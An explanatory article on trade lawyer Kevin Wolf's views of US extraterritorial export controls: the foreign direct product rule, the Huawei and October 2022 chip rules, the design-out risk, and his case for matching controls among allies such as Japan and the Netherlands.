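# Kevin Wolf on the foreign direct product rule, extraterritorial export controls and alignment with allies

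## Kevin Wolf and how the foreign direct product rule works

Kevin Wolf is a Washington trade lawyer who ran US export control policy at the Department of Commerce from 2010 to 2017, as Assistant Secretary for Export Administration. He has since testified often on how the United States should restrict technology sales to China. Much of that testimony concerns the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims control over goods that foreign companies make abroad using American technology. Under it, a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer can need a licence from Washington even if it contains no American parts and never enters the United States.

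Wolf is now a partner at the law firm Akin. According to his biography there, *Kevin J. Wolf*, he advises US semiconductor and other high-technology companies on complying with export rules, including limits on dealing with foreign organisations the government has blacklisted. When he testified in May 2024 to a commission that advises Congress on China, he was also a non-resident senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre. He said in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024) that his views were his own and that he was not arguing for or against any change in the law on behalf of anyone else.

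Even if one accepts that, his clients' interests are worth keeping in mind. American companies lose sales when Washington alone forbids a transaction and a foreign competitor fills the order, so they would benefit from controls that also bind the competitor. But in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021), Wolf called himself a "true believer" in export controls as a tool of national security and foreign policy. Congress still calls him as a witness, and House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) lists him for a November 2025 hearing on chipmaking tools.

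### Export controls, and why they cover chips

An export control is a legal requirement to get the government's permission before sending something to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The main US rules for commercial goods are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which also cover software, technical know-how, some military goods and "dual-use" items with both civil and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the EAR, and decides licence applications together with the departments of Defense, State and Energy.

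Wolf sorts controls into three kinds. List-based controls apply to named items, such as chips above a certain performance level. End-use controls apply to a purpose, so even an ordinary, unlisted pump or valve may need a licence if it is going into a Chinese factory for advanced chips. End-user controls apply to a recipient. The main American example is the Entity List, on which BIS puts foreign organisations it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy.

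For about 30 years after the Cold War, the United States and its allies mostly controlled things with a visible connection to a weapon. Wolf calls these "classical" controls, and his example is the radiation-hardened chip that a missile needs to function. The newer controls on China reach much further back along the supply chain, which Wolf explains to foreign audiences step by step. Engineers need a supercomputer to design a better missile, and the supercomputer needs advanced chips. The missile may also need AI to react faster, which takes more chips. Making the chips takes specialised machines, which need components and maintenance, and the United States now tries to control every one of these steps.

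Chipmaking equipment matters because a country that has it can make its own chips, and banning chip sales to that country then achieves little. On AI, Wolf pointed to a 2023 notice in which the Treasury Department argued that advanced chips and AI would speed up military decisions, help break encryption and extend mass surveillance. None of this requires a chip designed for military use. The same processors also run games and commercial data centres, so many of the foreign officials and businesspeople Wolf meets do not see what the chips have to do with security.

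### How the rule reaches goods made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. It also covers certain foreign-made goods, and the foreign direct product rule is one of the two ways it does so.

The foreign direct product rule is a family of rules. Wolf counted ten in May 2024, and Timewell (2026), a Japanese company, counted eleven in October 2026. They share a structure, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* sets out in columns covering what went into the product, what the product is, and where it is going.

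The first step concerns the inputs, and a foreign-made item can qualify in two ways. It may be the "direct product" of American technology or software that the rule specifies, as when an engineer uses US software to produce a chip design. Or it may come from a factory, or from a "major component" of a factory, that is itself the direct product of such technology. The second route is much wider because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, as a major component. Its *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) confirmed that any equipment involved in any stage of production is essential.

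The older versions of the rule cover only products that BIS already controls for a stated reason, such as military items. Some newer versions cover any product.

The last step is the destination, which is either a group of countries or a set of named organisations, depending on the version of the rule. Where the target is an organisation, the rule applies only if the seller has "knowledge" that it is involved, which in US export law includes being aware of a high probability that it is.

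An item that passes all three steps is "subject to the EAR", which means only that US export law applies to it. The seller must then check whether that law requires a licence for this item, buyer and use. Often it does not, and sometimes an exception is available. If a licence is required, the regulations set a policy for reviewing applications, ranging from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial. In Wolf's reading, a presumption of denial means the applicant has to convince all the agencies that the end use and end user are acceptable.

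Wolf objects to the common practice of calling a licence a "waiver". He argues that the government deliberately requires licences for more transactions than it wants to stop so that it can review them beforehand, and that it would impose an embargo if it wanted to stop them all. That is a fair account of the system as a whole, but it is less reassuring to a company facing a presumption of denial, which in practice can come close to a ban.

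### Two neighbouring controls

The other way US export controls reach foreign-made goods is the de minimis rule, which depends on what a product contains rather than how it was made. The seller divides the total value of the controlled American content by the value of the whole product. For most destinations, including China, the product falls under US law if that share exceeds 25%. For a few countries under the tightest restrictions, such as Iran, the threshold is 10%. So a European machine worth $1 million with $200,000 of controlled American parts would fall under US law if shipped to Iran, but not if shipped to China.

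For some goods the threshold is zero, so any controlled American content is enough. BIS applies a zero threshold to certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, when they are bound for advanced chip production. It makes an exception if the exporting country has put the same machines on its own control list, as Japan did in 2023 and the Netherlands in 2024.

Wolf uses "extraterritorial controls" to mean the de minimis rule and the foreign direct product rule. US-person controls, by contrast, restrict people and companies instead of goods. An American engineer may need a licence to service a machine in a Chinese chip factory even if the machine has no American content and was made without American technology. These controls had long covered support for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and in October 2022 BIS extended them to support for advanced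 chip production in China.

### From 1959 to Huawei

The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959. For six decades it was a narrow measure, meant to stop companies from avoiding controls on sensitive goods by making the same goods abroad with American know-how. Three of the versions BIS listed in its 2022 reorganisation still have this form. One covers items controlled for national security reasons, one covers satellites and related items, and one covers military goods. Each applies only to certain types of product and certain destination countries.

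The fourth on that list was new in kind and came out of the campaign against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. BIS had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. That cut it off from American goods, but factories in Taiwan could keep making chips for it as long as those chips stayed below the de minimis threshold. In May 2020 BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule aimed at chips made to Huawei's own designs. Huawei could still buy other companies' chips off the shelf, so in August 2020 BIS extended the rule to any foreign-made item that was the product of specified US technology, software or equipment, if Huawei was involved in the transaction. Lawyers call it the "footnote 1" rule because a footnote in the Entity List marks the Huawei companies it covers.

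Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a chip for Huawei. Of the 101 machines on its production line, 100 involve no American technology and one is an American machine that inspects the wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. The chip has no American parts, so the de minimis rule does not apply.

The foreign direct product rule can bring the wafer under US law because of the machine that inspects it. The machine is the product of US technology that the rule specifies, and because testing counts as a stage of production, it is a major component of the factory even though it only looks at the wafer. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022), a set of official questions and answers from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), treats chips tested on American equipment the same way. This version of the rule covers any item, including every kind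 of chip and both finished and unfinished wafers. If the factory knows that Huawei is the buyer, the wafer is subject to US law and needs a licence. BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial, or case by case if the item can support only telecommunications below the 5G level.

Wolf described this situation to the *New York Times* in July 2023. If a factory has one US tool and 100 others, he said in remarks republished by Akin (2023), the US tool "taints any wafer moving across the line." He added that every chip factory in the world uses some American tools, so the rule had "subjected all semiconductors on the planet to American law."

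The first remark is accurate, provided that the tool is of a type the rule specifies. The second, taken literally, goes too far, because the same wafer would not come under the Huawei rule if it were sold to a German carmaker with no link to Huawei. The American tool makes control possible, but the customer's identity decides whether the rule applies. The example also understates the rule's reach, since a machine built in Japan or Europe counts too if it is itself the direct product of the specified US technology. Some of the 100 "non-American" tools in a real factory might therefore also make the wafer subject to control.

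The rule also covers products other than advanced chips. BIS penalised Seagate for selling hard disk drives to Huawei. The drives were ordinary commercial products, but Seagate had made them with equipment that was the product of specified US technology.

### The model for later controls

Wolf regards the August 2020 rule as the turning point. He testified in 2024 that the idea behind it became "the defining characteristic" of all the significant extraterritorial controls on China and Russia that followed. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, BIS announced two such rules for Russia and Belarus on February 24, 2022, less than 24 hours after Russian troops crossed into Ukraine. Later that year, BIS extended the Huawei approach to Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing, under another footnote in the Entity List.

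That extension was part of a much larger package, the chip rules of October 2022. Three weeks before they came out, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States would no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and would seek as large a lead as possible in fields such as advanced chips. The October rules therefore aimed to stop or delay the development and production in China of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, supercomputers and the processors used for AI. They combined list-based, end-use, end-user and US-person controls with new foreign direct product rules for advanced computing chips and supercomputers. Another foreign direct product rule, for chipmaking equipment, followed in December 2024.

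On the day of the announcement, Wolf told the *New York Times* that the rules were "a fundamental shift in the use of export controls" (Akin, *NY Times Quotes Kevin Wolf on China Chip Ban*, 2022). Unlike the Huawei rule, which had punished one company, the October rules treated China's ability to make these things for itself as the threat, whichever company made them.

### Wolf's idea for a presumption

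The Huawei rule is fairly simple to apply to one chip and one factory. It is harder to apply to real supply chains, because the company that sells to the target may know little about how its suppliers made their components, and the suppliers may not know who the final customer is. According to the official answers, a supplier that knows some of its parts will end up in products for Huawei, but not which parts or how many, must ask its customer. If the customer does not answer, the supplier needs a licence for the whole shipment. A manufacturer whose finished product is outside US law must still confirm that someone holds a licence for the components in it that are subject to the rule before sending it to Huawei.

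In a footnote to his May 2024 testimony, Wolf raised an alternative to the current approach, which he noted requires evidence of knowledge. BIS could declare that any item containing a semiconductor is presumptively subject to the EAR if it is bound for one of the end uses, end users or destinations that the foreign direct product rules target. In his view, this would make compliance far simpler and put American and allied companies on a more equal footing. It would also help with enforcement, particularly against the diversion of goods to Russia.

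His reasoning rests on the claim in the main text that all semiconductors are made partly with equipment that is the direct product of covered US technology or software. If so, the rules already reach nearly everything the presumption would catch, and the presumption would mainly shift the burden of proof to the seller. A company selling washing machines to a listed Russian buyer could no longer say that it did not know which tools made the chips inside. Wolf did not explain how a seller might rebut the presumption. The claim will become less true if factories learn to do without American equipment, which he expects in the long run.

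He offered this as "an idea to discuss" and left it out of the nine recommendations he asked the commission to pass on to Congress. It is also consistent with his clients' interests, since goods made in the United States are always subject to the EAR and the extra burden would fall mainly on foreign competitors. Still, he would hardly have suggested extending US control, by presumption, to everything with a chip in it if he thought it illegitimate for Washington to control foreign-made goods. Wolf accepts the foreign direct product rule as a tool but objects to relying on it for long without the cooperation of the countries whose companies it binds.

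## Why Wolf expects extraterritorial controls to lose force

Wolf's main objection is that a control only the United States imposes usually works at first and then weakens as foreign companies find ways around it. Eventually, he thinks, it can hurt American companies without keeping anything from China. He applies this argument to the foreign direct product rule too, even though that rule binds foreign companies as well as American ones.

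Wolf's argument depends on narrow senses of "effective" and "counterproductive." A control is "effective" if it keeps the item from its target, whatever the source. If a Chinese factory buys a Japanese machine instead of an American one, the control has failed, even if every American company obeyed it. A control is "counterproductive" if foreign competitors collect the income that American companies give up. In *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*, Wolf (2023) told a House subcommittee that a competitor can use that income to out-innovate the American company or displace it entirely.

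Wolf cites the policy statement in the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, the law that authorises the EAR, to support his view that unilateral controls become ineffective and counterproductive over time. Congress declared there that multilateral controls are the most effective, and that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective at keeping those items from end users. Wolf's claim goes further than this, because what Congress said about unilateral controls covers only goods that buyers can already get elsewhere. Congress did not address goods that only American companies make or predict that foreign versions would appear, so Wolf's prediction that they will needs separate evidence.

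### The argument step by step

It starts from American dominance. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* gives market shares for deposition tools, which lay thin films of material on a wafer. Two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, hold 91% of the market for one major type and all of the market for another. A Chinese factory that loses access to such tools has almost nowhere else to go, so a US control has an immediate effect. (The dominance is uneven: two Japanese companies hold 84% of the market for a third type.)

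The control also gives foreign manufacturers a reason to change their products. If a European machine falls under US law because it contains an American component, Washington can stop its maker from selling it to a Chinese customer. The maker can avoid this by removing whatever brings the machine under US law. *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes two ways of doing so. "Designing out" means finding another source for the American technology, and "designing around" means inventing something that makes it unnecessary. Wolf adds that customers who cannot predict the next US rule may drop even harmless American parts to have a stable supply.

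Once the American content and tools are gone, neither the de minimis rule nor the foreign direct product rule applies, and China gets its machine. The American toolmaker has lost the Chinese order, and the American parts supplier its European customer. Something similar happened with commercial communications satellites in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping Away at Global Semiconductor Supply Chains*.

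The incentive can be strong. In an invented example, a European toolmaker earns $120 million a year in profit from China until a new US rule stops those sales. Replacing the American parts and software would cost $200 million. If sales then return to their old level, the profit of $10 million a month would cover that cost in 20 months.

This leaves out the time the redesign takes and the risk that Washington widens the rule again. If the company expects a 50% chance that a new rule will block the redesigned machine from the start, its expected profit halves and covering the cost takes 40 months. If its own government adopts the same control, the redesign earns nothing in China.

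### What he thought was working in 2024

Wolf did not tell the commission in May 2024 that all this had already happened. He said he was reporting "anecdotes and impressions", and his verdicts varied by control. He judged the foreign direct product rules "quite effective" at delaying and disrupting the production of goods that depend on chips. He expected much the same from the Japanese and Dutch controls on specific machines, which had only begun to take effect in 2023.

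He was harsher about the US-only end-use, end-user and US-person controls. He said they had been disruptive and would work for a while, but were "quickly becoming ineffective" because no other country had adopted any of them. A Japanese company could sell an unlisted pump to an advanced Chinese chip factory or send an engineer to repair a machine there, which an American company could not do.

These controls can therefore fail much faster than the foreign direct product rule, because the Japanese company does not have to redesign anything if US law never applied to its pump. Wolf's impression was that such controls were already eliminating American jobs, though he had little data he could share.

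Wolf's statement about other countries is slightly out of date. Japan and the Netherlands now restrict some specified tools by end user, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), the House Select Committee on the CCP's investigation of the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment. But no ally restricts the supply of all tools and services to the Chinese companies on US lists.

### The chips inside the machine

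Removing American technology from a chipmaking tool is harder than replacing a few parts. Even if the invented European toolmaker replaced every American component and all its American software, the machine's control electronics would still contain chips that a factory in Taiwan or Japan made using some American equipment. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that BIS could apply the foreign direct product rule to any foreign chipmaking tool, because every such tool contains chips produced with US technology.

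The toolmaker could escape a rule written that way only by using chips from a factory with no covered equipment. Wolf told the commission in May 2024 that no such factory existed. In the same testimony he called the rule's effectiveness over the medium and long term "fleeting". Both statements can be true only if "long term" means long enough for someone to build chip factories without American technology.

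That may be less remote for a toolmaker than it sounds. Control electronics can often use older types of chip, and Chinese toolmakers are most competitive in equipment for making those. A factory free of American equipment would probably make older chips first. Even so, the company in the example could no longer do the $200 million redesign by itself, and the 20-month payback would mean little.

### Who has tried to drop American technology

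The clearest attempts are Chinese. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), Gregory Allen describes a campaign that the memory-chip maker YMTC began in 2019 to remove American technology from its production. More than 800 full-time staff at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the time, so the case supports Wolf's point that fear of future rules can be enough to prompt such efforts. Industry sources also told Allen that Chinese customers were requiring toolmakers to remove US citizens from their supply chains and to ship from outside the United States.

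The Chinese government has also pushed chipmakers to buy domestic tools. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Promotes Domestic Chip Tool Adoption Under 50% Rule* (2025) cites a Korean press report that officials expect chipmakers to buy one Chinese tool for every foreign one they import. China's leading toolmakers all reported record revenue and profits for 2025, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

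Lithography shows how hard full replacement is. In October 2026, Chiu wrote in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* that leading Chinese chipmakers might receive a domestic immersion lithography machine by the end of the year. These machines print finer patterns by placing water between the lens and the wafer. Chiu judged that the Chinese version was not yet ready for production. China had aimed to make one before 2025.

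South Korea's chipmakers may also be hedging. Samsung and SK Hynix run large factories in China that depend on American tools. In 2025 Washington revoked the waivers that had let them import those tools freely, then approved shipments for 2026 under an annual licence, as The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reported. Reuters' *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026) cited three people saying both companies were evaluating etching machines from the Chinese firm AMEC for these factories. Two of them said the tests began about two years earlier, when it was unclear whether Washington would keep allowing the imports. Both companies told Reuters that they had not tested AMEC's tools for use in China. If the sources are right, the tests match Wolf's prediction about uncertainty, though they involve only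 one type of machine and the factories are still full of American equipment.

Public evidence that a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker has redesigned a machine to escape US law is hard to find. Allen quotes a Japanese executive who planned duplicate supply chains for a US-led bloc and a Chinese-led bloc, but this shows only an intention. The lack of evidence is a weak objection to Wolf's view, because the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The companies best able to design out American parts have therefore had little reason to do it.

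American companies instead moved production abroad. Allen found that the three largest US toolmakers' equipment sales in China were 1.1 times US exports of such equipment to China in 2016, 1.6 times in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told him that much of the shift began as a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to shipments from US soil. But according to Kharon, a research firm, Applied Materials partly assembled some machines in the United States and sent them to South Korea to be finished, wrongly concluding that this took them outside US rules. Moving production abroad lets a company keep its revenue, but the United States loses the manufacturing jobs.

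### Who gained the sales

The last step in Wolf's argument, that foreign competitors take the business, has mixed support. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that non-American toolmakers substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened controls on American ones. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, also argue that toolmakers from third countries used the US controls to win Chinese customers. Two equipment companies, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for that study and had a direct interest in its conclusion.

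However, American toolmakers did not lose the Chinese market overall. Allen found that the top three increased their revenue in China faster than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). He thinks the most likely explanation is that Chinese factories stockpiled machines before the next round of controls. The American companies might have sold even more without the controls, and the stockpiling may have hidden a loss that will appear later.

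More recent figures suggest that the foreign toolmakers that benefited are now losing business too. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026) says the drop, in the year to March 2026, was the first ever and links it to stronger Chinese competition. Korean toolmakers are reportedly losing orders to cheaper Chinese machines as well. This is a problem for Wolf's remedy, because if Japan adopts the same controls as the United States, Tokyo Electron cannot take an order that Lam Research had to refuse, but a Chinese toolmaker still can.

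### The case that American leverage will last

Allen questions whether US controls are the reason China is trying to replace American technology. Beijing called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors in 2006 and set detailed targets for chipmaking equipment in 2015, years before the modern controls began. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew quickly both before and after the controls. China also came to dominate solar-cell equipment, which the United States did not control. Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese companies and officials keener to buy local tools, but argues that being keener is not enough to make the tools work. If China would try to replace American tools in any case, selling to it freely would not preserve the market for long.

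Others argue that Washington has barely used the power it has. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Fab Whack a Mole*, calls the toolmakers' complaints of harm "far overblown" and suggests controlling equipment that contains any American content. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants to use the foreign direct product rule against allied toolmakers if their governments do not tighten their controls. Chiu argues that US rules already provide a way to act against the servicing of machines in China.

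Cymer, a California company, makes light sources for the lithography machines of the Dutch firm ASML. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, argues that components like these could give Washington legal authority over the whole machine. A light source is also much harder to replace than a pump or a valve.

Wolf could reply that this leverage looks durable partly because Washington has held back from using it. ASML's sales to China came to nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue, and with that much at stake it can pay for a very large redesign. Some who favour a tougher policy also see this danger. The American Enterprise Institute would extend the rule to allied machines only after diplomacy had failed. Allen told a House hearing in April 2025 that extending it could lead allies to develop substitutes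 for the American parts, as Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* reported.

The disagreement is about how long it takes to design out American technology, which Wolf has never estimated. If it takes three years, he is right that the rule is a poor foundation for policy. If it takes 15, a government that mainly wants to delay China's progress in AI may decide that is enough. The evidence so far suggests that replacing one type of tool takes years and that removing American technology from the whole supply chain takes much longer. His prediction is therefore plausible but less urgent than the word "fleeting" implies.

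### When he would act alone

Wolf accepts unilateral controls in several situations. He thinks the United States should restrict instruments of torture and tools of mass surveillance on human rights grounds, without waiting for other countries. He calls this a moral imperative, even if the buyer can find another supplier. He also supports unilateral controls needed to prevent harm to soldiers or others.

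He makes another exception where the United States has a unique advantage in a technology and national security requires controlling it. This could cover much chipmaking equipment, because American companies hold so much of the market for some types of tool. Wolf's position therefore leaves room for many of the controls whose decline he predicts, but he adds a time limit. The 2018 law lets BIS control "emerging and foundational" technologies unilaterally, but by Wolf's account it also requires those controls to become multilateral within three years unless there is a good reason to keep them unilateral. He therefore thinks officials should have good reason to expect the relevant allies to follow soon before they act alone. BIS did not use that part of the law for its October 2022 chip rules, because it did not want to wait for the public comment period.

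### An office to measure the results

Wolf told Congress in 2023 that BIS lacked the resources to properly evaluate the effectiveness of any of its controls, and a year later he said the same of "most" of them. He also said the staff working on export controls was not much larger than when he left in 2017, although the job had grown enormously. Allen said in April 2025 that the bureau's inflation-adjusted budget had fallen since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

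Wolf wants Congress to fund an office in the Commerce Department, similar to one the Treasury was setting up for sanctions, to study new and existing controls. Before a control took effect, the office would estimate its side effects and check whether foreign companies could supply a substitute. Afterwards, it would assess whether the target was still getting the item from any country and what the control was costing American industry. It would report regularly to Congress. The 2018 law already requires the government to continually evaluate how controls affect American technological leadership.

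Such an office could test Wolf's argument, which now depends heavily on what companies tell him and other researchers. It would need the companies' confidential sales data, which he suggested the commission seek while protecting it from public disclosure. It would also have to separate lasting demand from stockpiling, since a toolmaker's sales to China can rise just before a control starts to hurt the company.

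## Wolf's case for matching controls in allied countries

To keep controls from losing their effect over time, Wolf proposes that the other countries that make the goods adopt the same controls under their own laws. He calls such controls "plurilateral", meaning that several like-minded countries coordinate them outside the standing international bodies that normally decide which goods to control. A Dutch company that removed every American part from a machine to escape US law would still be subject to the Dutch controls.

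Wolf (2023), in *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, added that some technologies have no American element that would let Washington claim jurisdiction. He asked how the United States could write a foreign direct product rule for AI software, data sets or algorithms. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, BIS tried something close to this in January 2025 with a rule on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

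Wolf's first example of allied controls was the response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. More than 30 other countries joined the United States in restricting exports to Russia. In return, BIS did not apply its new foreign direct product rules for Russia to goods shipped from countries with comparable controls.

### The deal with the Netherlands and Japan

Getting allies to match controls on China was harder, because no invasion had brought them together. The United States restricted chipmaking equipment on its own in October 2022 and then needed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimated that China would probably have taken decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but might have needed only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

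The three governments reportedly reached an informal agreement in Washington in January 2023 but have not published its details. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands began enforcing rules on advanced lithography machines in September. Neither government named China as the target.

When Wolf testified to the Senate on February 28, 2023, the deal was still unfinished. He expected it to be a significant accomplishment because he thought it was the first time since the Cold War, except in response to an invasion, that allies had jointly restricted exports of specific goods to a specific country outside the standing bodies. An expert interviewed by War on the Rocks later called the deal a political success for much the same reason.

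But the deal covered only named machines. Neither country limited its citizens' work for advanced Chinese chip factories, as the United States had done, or stopped its companies from selling unlisted goods to those factories. Neither adopted anything like the Entity List. A Dutch company could still sell unlisted parts to a Chinese company trying to build its own chipmaking tools. Wolf therefore told the Senate that the deal would be neither completely effective nor fair to American companies, and hoped it was only a start.

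The allies also moved slowly. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data showing that China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of the machines came from the Netherlands and Japan, which had announced their controls but not yet begun enforcing them.

### Which gaps have closed

The lists of controlled machines have come closer together. BIS mostly aligned its own list with the Dutch and Japanese ones in October 2023. The Netherlands extended its licence requirement to older immersion lithography machines in September 2024, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*. Chinese chipmakers had been stockpiling these machines and using them to make more advanced chips by exposing each wafer several times. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that they bought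 nearly 90 suitable machines in 2024.

The gap in services has narrowed less. The Dutch government clarified that its rules cover spare parts and software updates for restricted machines, as Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls* reported. But ASML still often services immersion machines at Chinese factories. The machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and in April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute was still urging Washington to persuade the Dutch to stop this servicing.

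CSIS found in March 2025 that no ally had publicly imposed end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies in the way the United States had. Japan and the Netherlands now place end-user limits on some tools, which is a real change, but these limits are far narrower than the Entity List.

There are fewer signs of progress on end-use controls. In May 2025 two senior House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Zoe Lofgren, listed the lack of these controls and inconsistent licensing decisions among the remaining differences between the three countries. The gap over unlisted goods such as pumps therefore seems to remain.

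### What allied laws allow

Wolf says these gaps exist mainly because most allies lack the legal power to close them. Their export control laws grew out of four multilateral regimes, whose members agree by consensus on what to control. Three deal with nuclear technology, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was set up in 1996 and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Wolf, who called the allied systems "time capsules" from 1996, told the Senate that, with rare exceptions, allied laws cover only items on the regimes' lists and assistance with weapons of mass destruction.

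New items are hard to add to the Wassenaar list because each of the 42 members, including Russia, has a veto. Wolf noted that members had agreed to very few changes in 2022, and that Russia appeared to be blocking most allied proposals. Even in favourable conditions, an addition can take three years. The founding document also says the arrangement will not be directed against any state or group of states, which rules out a control aimed at China.

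The Australia Group, the regime for chemical and biological weapons, does not include Russia. In recent years it has been able to add items such as marine toxins and Novichok nerve agents, which Wolf cites as proof of what like-minded countries can do together. But the group has no authority over DNA sequencers used in human rights abuses, because its mandate covers only weapons.

CSIS agrees that allies' legal powers to control exports are much narrower than America's, but says this does not fully explain the gaps. European Union law lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and the Netherlands used that power for its 2023 rules. Japan used a law from 1949. Within months of Wolf's testimony, these laws had allowed both governments to control machines that no regime had listed.

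His argument is stronger for controls on end users. EU countries have to use sanctions law to restrict a particular foreign company. Japan keeps a list of foreign organisations, so Wolf slightly overstated his case when he said that only the United States had one. But Japan's list covers only organisations involved in weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

Services are a harder case for Wolf's argument. Allied laws already restrict citizens' help with weapons of mass destruction, and BIS based its October 2022 control on the same concern, telling Americans that supporting advanced chip production in China could amount to supporting such weapons. An ally might try to interpret its own law similarly, if the wording allowed it. Wolf told the commission in 2024 that no other country was willing to make this connection, which suggests that reluctance, as well as law, holds allies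 back.

New legal powers would not be enough on their own, and Wolf does not claim they would. He finds most allied officials unconvinced by the controls and sceptical of American motives.

### A successor to COCOM

During the Cold War, the United States and 16 allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). They kept common lists and consulted one another on individual licences. COCOM ended after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had more members and looser rules, replaced it.

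In a 2022 article, "COCOM's Daughter", Wolf and his CSET colleague Emily Weinstein proposed a new regime for a core group of allies that would work alongside the Wassenaar Arrangement. It would cover ordinary weapons-related items that Russia was blocking, as well as goods that matter for strategic competition with China or for human rights abuses. Wolf also wants it to cover end uses and end users, so that its members could act against a surveillance company that buys only ordinary computers.

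The allies had just shown over Ukraine that they could act together, but most had used sanctions law. Wolf and Weinstein feared that the cooperation would fade unless governments built it into their export control laws and institutions.

Wolf told the Senate that most responses to the article politely explained why its proposal would not work. One objection was that export control officials were already overstretched by the Russia controls and had no time to negotiate a new regime. Wolf agreed that the agencies were short of staff but said they should ask their legislatures for more. He thought all the alternatives were worse and would eventually cost more. Arranging this in a dozen other countries would be difficult, and BIS itself has struggled to get the money.

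Others said that the effort would be better spent on reforming Wassenaar. Wolf replied that any useful reform would target Russia and its allies, and that Russia can veto it. This seems to rule out reform as a replacement for his plan, at least while Russia remains a member, and Russia can also block its own removal.

### Common powers and a full-time envoy

Wolf wants the allies to change their laws without waiting for a new regime. He and colleagues drew up ten standards for export control agencies and suggested that the G7 announce them in 2023. The central one is that each agency should be able to quickly control unlisted goods, particular end uses, particular organisations and exports to a single country. His first priority would be controls on unlisted goods for military use in countries under arms embargoes.

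Having the same powers would not guarantee the same decisions. If Washington refused an American company a licence to sell a machine to a Chinese factory and Tokyo approved the sale of an equivalent Japanese one, the factory would still get its machine, even though both governments had controls. The standards therefore include sharing declassified intelligence and working towards common licensing policies. Unlike under COCOM, governments would not formally clear individual licences with one another, so each country would keep the final decision.

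The standards also rule out using export controls purely for trade protection. Wolf admits that this rule will be hard to apply to commercial goods, but he thinks governments that commit to it would at least have to explain the security purpose of each control in public.

Wolf cites foreign investment screening as evidence that Congress can help change allied laws. In a 2018 law, Congress called for more American help to allies in setting up systems to review foreign investments for security risks. Eleven EU countries had such a system in 2017. By the time Wolf testified in 2023, 25 of the 27 had one or were creating one. The comparison makes his proposal look a little easier to achieve than it is, because investment screening can protect domestic companies from foreign buyers, while an export control reduces their sales.

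In 2023 Wolf also asked for a senior official in the Commerce or State Department to negotiate matching controls with allies full time, and in 2024 he suggested a special envoy who would report to the White House. The envoy would visit each government to hear its concerns, explain the reasons for each control and help draft the laws. Wolf also wants allied defence ministries to take part in the talks. Most allied countries, unlike the United States, leave export controls to their trade and foreign ministries.

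He had asked for the standards to be ready in 2023. His 2024 recommendations repeated the request with the new year as the deadline.

### Wassenaar minus one

Some allies get around Russia's veto by agreeing informally, during Wassenaar's expert meetings, on controls that the arrangement would probably have adopted if Russia and a few others had not objected. Each country then enacts the controls under its own law. People in the field call this practice "Wassenaar minus one".

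Britain, France and Spain introduced controls of this kind in March 2024, and Japan followed in April. Each country controls some or all of a set of items that includes quantum computers, their cooling systems, metal 3D printers and additional chipmaking tools. The national lists do not match exactly, so a company selling the same product from two countries may face different rules.

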